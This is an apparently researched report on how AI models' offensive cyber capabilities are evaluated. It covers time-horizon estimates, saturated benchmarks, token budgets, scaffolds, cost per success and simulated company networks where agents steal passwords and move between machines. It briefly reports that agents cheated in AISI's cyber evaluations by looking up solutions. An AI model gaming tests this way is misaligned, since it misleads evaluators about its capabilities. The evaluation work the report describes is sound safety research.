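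Part of that apparent acceleration may come from the method. AISI's eight-month estimate used a trend going back to early 2023 and experts' estimates of every task's length. The later estimate covers only the period since reasoning models arrived and uses measured times for some tasks. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model before Mythos Preview is left out, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one model. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. This agreement makes a flaw in AISI's own tasks less likely to explain the fast pace, although METR's method has many of the same weaknesses.

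Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin, but the suite could no longer measure the size of that margin. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six longest tasks, which take an expert between eight and twelve hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them, and at the sixth too once AISI removed the token cap.

A perfect record of this kind puts a floor under the horizon but no ceiling over it. Suppose a model attempts six ten-hour tasks five times each and never fails, and that *β* is again 0.7. Each of the following success rates could produce that record:

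| True success rate on ten-hour tasks | Chance of 30 successes in 30 attempts | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 5% | 24 hours |
| 99% | 74% | 240 hours |
| 99.9% | 97% | 2,400 hours |

The longest horizon in the table is a hundred times the shortest, and 30 attempts are too few to rule out either. An evaluator would need hundreds of attempts, or much longer tasks, to tell a 99% success rate from a 99.9% one.

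Horizons are this sensitive because they magnify small differences in error rates. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives a simple model in which a task has independent steps and any mistake fails the task. An AI that errs on 1% of steps has an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 22 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length to about 45 steps. As the error rate approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit, while the score on a fixed set of tasks rises only from 99% towards 100%.

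Task length had also become a weaker predictor of difficulty. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt but failed more than a quarter of its attempts at the expert tier. Those failures must have been mostly on tasks that take people less than eight hours. If models fail short tasks as often as long ones, *β* falls towards zero and the fitted curve is nearly flat, so it may not cross 80% at any sensible task length. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are so high that horizons become "impossible to calculate".

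METR's tasks have a similar upper limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to METR's horizons and, following METR's rule, omits any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable estimates, but it also excludes the models that matter most for judging whether progress has sped up. AISI said in May 2026 that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it couldn't have determined which from its own test suite.

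### What a saturated suite can still do

A near-perfect score is good evidence that a model has the skills a suite tests. Mythos Preview solved competition puzzles from 2024 in all 350 attempts, so evaluators don't need a harder benchmark to establish that it can solve them. If a safety policy sets a threshold at that level of skill, evaluators can use the old suite to show with little effort that a new model has crossed it.

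Saturated suites are also useful for catching faults, because failures stand out when they are rare. If the next version of Mythos Preview scored 90% on the same tasks, it would fail about 35 times, compared with none for Mythos Preview. The model might have got worse or begun to refuse some requests, or the agent software might have broken. An evaluator can check the test setup by rerunning the older model, which should still score 100%.

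Weaker models still have room to improve on these tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks then in its suite to allow comparison with older results. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

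A suite close to saturation can make such gaps look too small, because a leading model already near the maximum score can't score much higher. Only eight of the 70 tasks were expert-level. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI gives that result less weight because it comes from only a few networks, but a ceiling effect on the suite would explain why the gap was larger on a harder test. However, AISI found the four-month gap at all four difficulty levels, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek still matched the same models when it used the full suite with a larger token budget. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, on the newer benchmark ExploitBench, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

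Evaluators can still compare models by cost when their success rates don't differ. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at 28 cents. That difference would matter to an attacker choosing between two reliable models, but average success rates don't show it.

A saturated suite can't show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. If Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview by Cybench alone, it would have found no change from Opus 4.6, which it had already released. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of abilities that Cybench couldn't measure.

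### Epoch's combined index

Epoch AI tried to recover the hidden differences by pooling benchmarks. Its Cyber-ECI gives each model a single score based on about fifteen benchmarks, counting each of AISI's four tiers as one. It adapts Epoch's general capabilities index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale using a statistical model from the same family as the logistic model above. A model doesn't need a result on every benchmark to get a score, and a strong result on a hard benchmark can separate two models that tie on the easy ones. Epoch also adjusted for ceilings below 100%. On ExploitGym, for example, it treated 65% as a perfect score because the benchmark's designers estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the full attack.

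On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own test on smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money.

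ExploitBench helps because it awards partial credit. It tests models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine and counts how many of 16 capabilities a model gains from each. Anthropic found that every model it tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further inside the engine's protected area.

Combining benchmarks can't add information that the benchmarks themselves lack. Anthropic ran into this limit with its own version of Epoch's general index, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the estimate of the model's ability had wide error bars. The Cyber-ECI will become just as imprecise once models master ExploitBench and its successors.

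Epoch AI built the index to test whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch answered that several of those benchmarks were nearly saturated and that some of the comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview. It concluded that Mythos Preview was "clearly a large improvement in exploit development", which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

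Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview had made a similar leap in finding flaws, because no unsaturated benchmark measured the ability to find them in source code. It looked instead at 21 notable organisations, where reports of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. The increase coincided with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch judged that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better recognised which flaws were serious.

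## Token budgets, agent software and repeated attempts

A model's hacking score depends on its setup, including its scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran Cybench on several models in July 2026 for *Beyond Success Rate*. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.1% of attempts, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 9.4%. Sol is a capable hacker that had solved all 22 of Irregular's challenges, but the researchers tested it with its safeguards on, and it refused 106 of 117 attempts.

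Evaluators can easily spot refusals, but a tight token budget is harder to notice because a model that runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that could never have solved the task.

### The AISI and Irregular budget study

Until late 2025, a larger budget per attempt rarely helped because most models could not stay on task for long. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March 2026, found that this had changed. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or passes through the agent loop.

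The scaffold resends the record at every step, and those tokens count towards the budget of 50 million each time. If the record is 100,000 tokens long, the budget allows at most 500 steps.

A long record also outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. AISI therefore used compaction, and Irregular did something similar. In typical compaction, once the record nears the limit, the scaffold replaces the older steps with a summary that the model writes.

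The newer models kept solving more tasks as the token budget grew, while the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Because the models used the same type of scaffold, AISI attributes the difference between newer and older models at least partly to the models, but it couldn't say how much was due to the models and how much to the scaffold.

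Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The gains must eventually shrink, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

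A follow-up that summer, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, suggests why the curve has this shape. For 78 of its hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task with the time a human expert takes, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion. If a suite has equal numbers of tasks in each doubling of expert time, from minutes to hours, then each doubling of the token budget lets agents solve about the same number of additional tasks.

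A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which shortens estimated time horizons. Increasing the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens raised AISI's estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

Long attempts are fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular paid under $1 per attempt on its easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few.

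### What the larger study added

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. The models ranged from o3, released in April 2025, to the newer version of Mythos Preview. Each model had five attempts per task, or 355 in all. At $10 an attempt, that would cost about $3,550 per model.

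McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but their bar for "still improving" was low. Over the last doubling of the budget, the success rate had to be rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is only 0.3 points over a single doubling, so two late successes in 355 attempts would be enough. Success rates had therefore not levelled off, but a much larger budget might not raise them much.

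Newer models could solve more of the tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens on the ones they solved. They also gained more from each tenfold increase in token budget, and ranking the models by that gain almost exactly reproduces their order of release. A low fixed token cap therefore understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, and makes progress look slower than it is.

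A larger token budget helps more on some tasks than on others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, going from 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. On medical questions, no model gained much beyond the usual budget. AISI thinks more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. The capture-the-flag tests made checking especially easy because the scaffold showed the model whether it had succeeded. A real attacker can also tell when they have opened a database, but one looking for flaws in a large program may suspect a flaw and have no way to confirm it.

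Evaluators can also divide a budget among several shorter attempts. McFadyen and colleagues tried this on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. With 10 million tokens in total, one long attempt solved 65.7% of tasks on average, while splitting the same budget into ten equal attempts solved 72.0% at least once. With less than about 5 million tokens in total, the single long attempt did better because the short ones ended too soon. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with it. The study did not repeat this comparison on hacking tasks.

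### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes accounting for both budget and reliability with the expected cost per success, defined as the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. On one of Irregular's cryptography challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost about $224, which many criminals could afford.

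The measure depends on when the evaluator stops each attempt. Here is an invented example with three different limits:

| Average cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.5% | $100 |
| $2.50 | 15% | about $17 |
| $10 | 30% | about $33 |

At the lowest limit, almost every attempt ends before the model makes any progress, so the money is wasted. At the highest, many attempts continue long after the model has made a fatal mistake or chosen an approach that can't work. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on their difficult challenges. Failed attempts tend to be expensive in other fields too. In the coding tests of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a typical failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a typical successful one.

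An attacker who can retry freely would choose the $2.50 attempts (middle row), because four of them cost as much as one $10 attempt but have a 48% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85^4), compared with 30%. An attacker who gets only one try would choose the $10 attempt.

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, so that they can measure a model's ability without overspending. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it is poorly suited to finding the limit of a model's ability. In the example, an evaluator who stopped there would report a 15% success rate for a model capable of 30%.

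Kassianik and his co-authors gave DeepSeek v4 Flash three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks, with a cap of $2.10 per attempt, and then calculated what it would have scored with a cap of $0.80. The higher cap raised the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4% and the total cost from $30.43 to $48.88. The average cost per success was 34 cents under the lower cap and 48 cents under the higher one, and the 12 extra successes cost about $1.54 each. They report higher averages, $1.03 and $1.45, because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the number of tasks solved in an average round.

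Irregular acknowledges that cost per success is a poor guide when a single failure can expose the attacker. Prices also change quickly, so a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. When a model never succeeds, the cost per success is undefined, so Irregular wants evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. Failing after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of inability than failing after $2.

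### Scaffolds and tools

The most direct evidence on tools comes from *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, a public suite, with different combinations of tools and prompts. Replacing an ordinary Linux system with one that had more than 100 security tools installed raised the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, more than the gap between the two best models, Claude 4.5 Opus (59%) and Gemini 3 Pro (52%). Adding advice to the prompt was less useful, and in the well-equipped system, automatically written prompts and tips for each type of challenge often lowered scores.

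The scaffold can matter even more. *SWE-Test* (2026) tests whether models can find inputs that send a program down a chosen path, a skill used in discovering flaws. Kimi K2.6 scored 16.7% (10 correct inputs) in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% (1 correct input) in a neutral one, although it made more tool calls in the neutral one. Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% (8 correct inputs) in its developer's scaffold and zero in the neutral one. These are only two models, and the counts are small.

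The choice of scaffold can explain little of the variance in results and still noticeably affect success rates. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Yet one model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. Even if attempts succeed 45% of the time in one scaffold and 55% in another, the choice between them explains only 1% of the variance.

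Stronger models do not always depend less on their scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) registered the prediction that they would, but the prediction failed when tested on general assistant tasks. The largest effect, 28 points, was on Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study.

The instructions also affect the results. In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, three models from 2025 each solved nine of ten challenges when told which website to attack. The testers then gave them the domain that hosted all ten and asked them to find whatever they could. The models failed to solve some of the nine challenges they had solved before, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

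### How much a few attempts can show

If a model completes a task in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could easily be higher or lower than 30%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well, which here is about 7% to 65%. A model at the bottom of that range would succeed 3 or more times in 10 attempts only 2.5% of the time, and a model at the top would succeed 3 or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

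A model that succeeds in all 12 of its attempts may still fail in later ones. If its success rate is *p*, the probability of 12 straight successes is *p*^12, which is 2.5% when *p* is about 74%. With 2.5% as the cutoff, the record is compatible with any success rate from about 74% up.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
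| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated office network in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, which is almost no evidence of which is better. The newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10. Even that improvement could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. The newer version also completed a second network that no model had finished before, which gave AISI better evidence that it was stronger.

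Cost per success is especially uncertain when successes are rare. Irregular reports a network challenge with a success rate of 4.16%, an average cost of $40.18 per attempt and a cost per success of $965. These figures are consistent with one success in 24 attempts, in which case the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the true cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000.

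Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty only about the model's performance on those tasks. For example, the standard error of 4.5 points for a score near 70% on AISI's expert tier assumes that all 105 attempts are independent. If the model always solves some of the 21 tasks and always fails the others, the repeats add no information, and the standard error for expert tasks in general is about 10 points.

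Evaluators can run fewer attempts by concentrating them where they are most informative. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool that stops testing a task once the estimate is precise enough. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, found that the method cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% in a trial with 200 items and ten planned attempts at each. The method stops later for weak models because their rare successes are easy to miss.

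### What a report needs to disclose

Readers can interpret a score only if the report gives:

- the budget in tokens, turns, time or money, and whether the success rate was still rising when attempts hit the limit
- the number of tasks and attempts, with the count of successes as well as the percentage
- the scaffold and its version, including how it shortens long records and whether it tells the model that an answer is correct
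- the tools installed in the test environment
- whether the agent had internet access, which may let it look up a solution (according to AISI's *Blog*, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026)
- the exact checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on

McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 publications with results on the benchmarks they studied, most of them outside cyber security, and found that 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts the model had at each task. By their count, AISI's 2024 posts on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet omitted both. AISI's newer posts usually include both, but its March 2026 study with Irregular described such reporting as still inconsistent across the field.

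## Long-horizon scenarios and simulated networks

A capture-the-flag task ends when the model finds the flag. In a real intrusion, breaking into one machine is usually only the start, and what the attacker does next depends on what they find there. Evaluators use long-horizon scenarios to test whether a model can carry out this kind of multi-step attack. Many of these scenarios take place in simulated networks called cyber ranges.

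### How a chain of steps breaks

Suppose an agent has to copy the payroll file of a fictional furniture company. It starts on a laptop in the sales office, and the file is on a finance server that the laptop can't reach. The agent finds a password on a shared drive and uses it to log in to a warehouse computer. From there it can reach the company's backup server, which holds a copy of the file.

An agent that can do each of these things separately may still never get the file. It may lose track of what it has learned, for example if it summarises its record and leaves out which password opens the warehouse computer. It may spend half its budget on a badly maintained printer that gives it no route to the file. If the backup server turns out to be well protected, the agent has to recognise this and look for another route. It also has to recover from its own mistakes. If it crashes the warehouse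 computer with a careless command, it needs a new way in.

A task with one target and one flaw reveals little about how a model would handle a long attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the article introducing the firm's suite of scenarios, reports that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail to put them in sequence or fix their own errors.

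Small error rates also build up over a long attack, as in the earlier ten-step example. A model that completes each of *n* independent steps with probability *p* finishes them all with probability *p*^*n*. At 97% per step, it finishes a 32-step attack 38% of the time, and at 99%, about 72% of the time. Because two extra percentage points per step nearly double the completion rate, a gradual gain in reliability can look like a sudden jump on a long attack.

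Agents can usually retry, and this changes the result a great deal. The last column of this table assumes that the agent gets a second, independent try at any step it fails:

| Success rate per try | Chance of finishing 32 steps with one try at each | Chance with up to two tries at each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A second try helps this much only if the first failure was bad luck. A model that doesn't know how to get past a certain kind of login will probably fail on the tenth try too. Steps also affect one another. Finding an administrator's password can make the next five steps easy, while a wrong guess about the network's layout can make a much later step fail.

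The steps also aren't equally hard. If a model always completes 31 of the 32 steps but completes the other only 30% of the time, it finishes 30% of its attempts. Its average success rate per step is about 98%, so the formula would predict that it finishes 49%. The formula therefore helps explain why long attacks are difficult, but it can't forecast how often a particular model will finish one.

### Irregular's scenarios

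Irregular starts each CyScenarioBench scenario from a real incident. Its staff study the attacker's decisions and constraints and turn them into an attack tree, with the goal at the top and the possible routes to it branching below. In the furniture company's tree, one branch might lead to the payroll file through the backup server and another through an accountant's laptop. Notes on each step list the skills it needs and the conditions that must already hold, such as having a certain password.

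Irregular then builds a new network to fit the tree, with its own layout and machines. Like the atomic challenges, the scenarios are private, although a model's training data may well include accounts of the incidents they are based on.

The suite has three nested levels. A task tests one skill, such as adjusting a piece of attack code. A path is a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree. A campaign is a full attack with several possible paths, obstacles and uncertainty. If a model passes the tasks but fails the campaign, the evaluator knows that it has trouble combining skills it already has. But Irregular's 2026 reports on individual models give results only for whole scenarios, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

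The simulated companies have login portals, internal wikis, outdated systems and monitoring tools that react to an intruder. In some scenarios, the agent has to find a password in a meeting recording. Others have simulated employees whose security awareness varies with their jobs. An agent that tries to deceive them has to keep its story consistent over several exchanges, possibly while posing as more than one person.

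Irregular also records how each model fails. Its categories include losing track of earlier information, choosing the wrong branch, making a plan that leads to a dead end and failing to fix a fault. It counts how often a model hallucinates an impossible change in the situation, such as having access to a machine it never entered. Irregular says its measurements of how errors build up are still coarse and may miss gradual decline.

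One of Irregular's aims is to find out whether a model could guide an unskilled person through an attack. A model that finishes a scenario alone probably has most of the knowledge needed to give such guidance. But the scores Irregular has published for 2026 models come only from agents working alone.

Irregular's results for three of those models differ widely:

| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success rate |
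|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | Not given | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% |

Sol succeeded in 98% of its attempts at Irregular's small network tasks but only 28% of its attempts at the scenarios. Irregular found that Sol performed worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period or decisions under time pressure. It judged Sol unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish.

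Astra improved on Sol mainly by being more consistent. Scenarios that a model never solves add nothing to its average, so if Irregular made the same number of attempts at each scenario, Sol succeeded about 44% of the time on the seven it could solve, and Astra about 66% of the time on its nine. Irregular reports that one of the nine was a scenario no earlier OpenAI model had solved. The suite shrank from 11 scenarios to 10 between the two reports, without explanation, but Sol's average barely changed, so the smaller suite can't explain Astra's lead.

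A model can do much better on small tasks than on long ones, as the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), it solved three atomic tasks that required several stages of exploitation and a new approach after the first one failed. In the scenarios, it often completed its reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to use that progress to complete the remaining steps. Irregular rated its overall cyber ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though all three did better on the scenarios. It concluded that GLM-5.2 lagged more in sustained execution than in technique.

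### How AISI built its ranges

AISI began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks left out too much of what happens inside a company's network. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that most such tasks involve only Linux servers, although company networks also run Windows. The networks in these tasks are usually flat, so every machine can reach every other, and they rarely contain convincing false leads. Much of a real attack is tedious searching, which competition designers leave out because players would find it boring. Ghanem suspected that this searching was among the most useful things to test.

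Long-horizon scenarios required different infrastructure from capture-the-flag tasks, which typically run in a few containers. AISI chose to run full virtual computers on its own physical servers. This lets it include Windows machines, divide the network with firewalls and safely install outdated software. It also lets evaluators check for effects other than finding a hidden string, such as whether the agent changed the behaviour of an emulated industrial controller.

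AISI also decided against generating its networks automatically. A program can combine known weaknesses into many different layouts, but it cannot easily produce a coherent set of clues, such as a document on one machine that describes another part of the network. Ranges designed by hand are scarce. Ghanem said this was because people who can build them are mostly busy defending real networks, and because existing ranges for training people often restrict what the player can do.

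SpecterOps, a security company, helped design and build the ranges that AISI used for its first published results. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* says that its scenarios use attack paths from its work for clients, which makes the individual techniques realistic. It also says that each scenario has a known way to finish, so a competent attacker can always succeed, which isn't true of a real company.

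"The Last Ones", the larger of AISI's first two ranges, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. According to The Decoder, it has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and marks nine milestones. The last milestone is "Full network takeover", according to monkfrom.earth's description of AISI's chart.

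"Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment in factories and power stations. Models took longer to solve it even though it has fewer steps.

In both ranges, the attacker already has a way into the network. Ghanem said there are many ways to get initial access and that AISI was more interested in what an agent could do afterwards. The ranges therefore don't test whether a model can trick an employee into giving up a password or get through a company's outer defences.

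### Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the averages by up to 59%. No model finished the scenario, and the best single attempt completed 22 steps. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

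Two months after Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. These are AISI's results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
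| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took AISI's first results for GPT-5.5, which also included its capture-the-flag scores, as a sign that OpenAI had nearly caught up. But ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models, and the one extra success that AISI later reported for GPT-5.5 is not enough to rank them either.

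The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, and AISI noted that a large jump in ability doesn't always come with a new model release. A developer that tests only the first version of a model could miss such a jump.

By late July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts, according to the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that NIST published. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished the scenario once, about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and its developer planned to release the weights within days.

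The best models' average scores were so close to the maximum of 32 steps that The Last Ones was also becoming less able to distinguish between them. It could still identify weaker models, such as GLM-5.2, which averaged only 11 steps.

These results come from very few networks, mainly because the ranges are difficult to build. Running the tests is a smaller obstacle, since AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2. A model that happens to know the software in one range could do unusually well there, and evaluators wouldn't discover this by running ten more attempts on the same network.

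### Scoring an unfinished attack

If AISI had counted only complete attacks, GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 would both have scored zero. Counting steps showed that models were improving for more than a year before any of them completed the attack. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used, with the best and worst attempts at each point, so readers can see where progress slows.

Evaluators can measure such progress by setting checkpoints in advance and recording which ones the agent passes. Ghanem described this method in 2025, along with automatic graders that read the record of an attempt and summarise where the agent struggled. Checkpoint results are easier to compare across models, while the summaries are more useful for understanding why an attempt failed.

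Step counts are a weak measure of progress because steps take different amounts of work. The best attempt by any of the seven models reached step 22, covering 69% of the steps, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need only about 6 of the full 14 hours to get that far, or 43% of the time. By their estimate, an expert would average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes on each of the last ten. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours, so these figures are rough, but the first 22 steps clearly involve much less than two-thirds of the work.

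The results also suggest that some steps act as barriers. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, and the agent had one try at each, a model that averaged 16 steps would get past step 22 in about a third of its attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but no attempt in the paper got past step 22. In AISI's chart, GLM-5.2 keeps pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalls. A model that learns to pass one of these barriers could gain many steps at once, which would look like a large general improvement.

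Averages can hide this pattern. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but three of its ten attempts reached 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A model that always stopped at step 22 would have the same average but would never take over the network.

AISI says its charts can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the technical skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Reading the records can help. Irregular's account of GLM-5.2 supports the second explanation for that model, because its technique was good on smaller tasks, although Irregular used different networks from AISI's.

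The order of the steps also affects what a scenario can measure. In Cooling Tower, an agent has to get through ordinary office computers before it can interfere with the industrial equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the office computers, so its ability to attack industrial systems wasn't tested. AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking them.

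An evaluator could address this gap by starting some attempts inside the industrial section, with the earlier steps already done. That would measure industrial skill directly, while full attempts would still show whether a model could get that far unaided. The newer version completed the scenario three times, so it must have passed the industrial steps each time, but those attempts don't show how it would do with other equipment.

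### An open set of ranges

AISI and Irregular keep their networks private, but a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published its own in June 2026. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, along with the software that runs agents on them and scores the results.

Only 43 of the 156 machines are part of an intended attack route. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, so an agent that examines every machine equally will waste most of its effort. The networks have between three and seven sections, and an agent has to go through particular machines to move between them. Some machines restart during the test, which cuts off any agent that hasn't secured a way back in. Some networks also have antivirus software or another AI agent acting as a defender.

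An agent proves that it has taken over a machine by writing a small file in a specified folder. If the task requires an administrator's powers, only an administrator can write to that folder. The scoring software checks each machine for these files, so the agent gets credit for every target it takes over, even if it never completes the route. It can't earn credit just by claiming success in its final report.

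Liu and colleagues tested six models, each with up to 500 steps and two hours per attempt. They made three attempts on each range at each of three hint levels. Without hints, the agent received only the addresses of the first machines it could reach. At the next level, it also got a map of the network, and at the highest level a list of specific weaknesses. The table gives the average share of targets that each model took over:

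| Model | No hints | Map of the network | Map and list of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

The map hardly helped, because it showed the agents which machines existed but not which ones were worth attacking or how to reach them. The list of weaknesses doubled Opus 4.7's score and raised GPT-5.5's by almost half, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the right target. But even with the list, GPT-5.5 missed more than half the targets on a typical attempt, so it also had trouble carrying out an attack when it already had the main information it needed.

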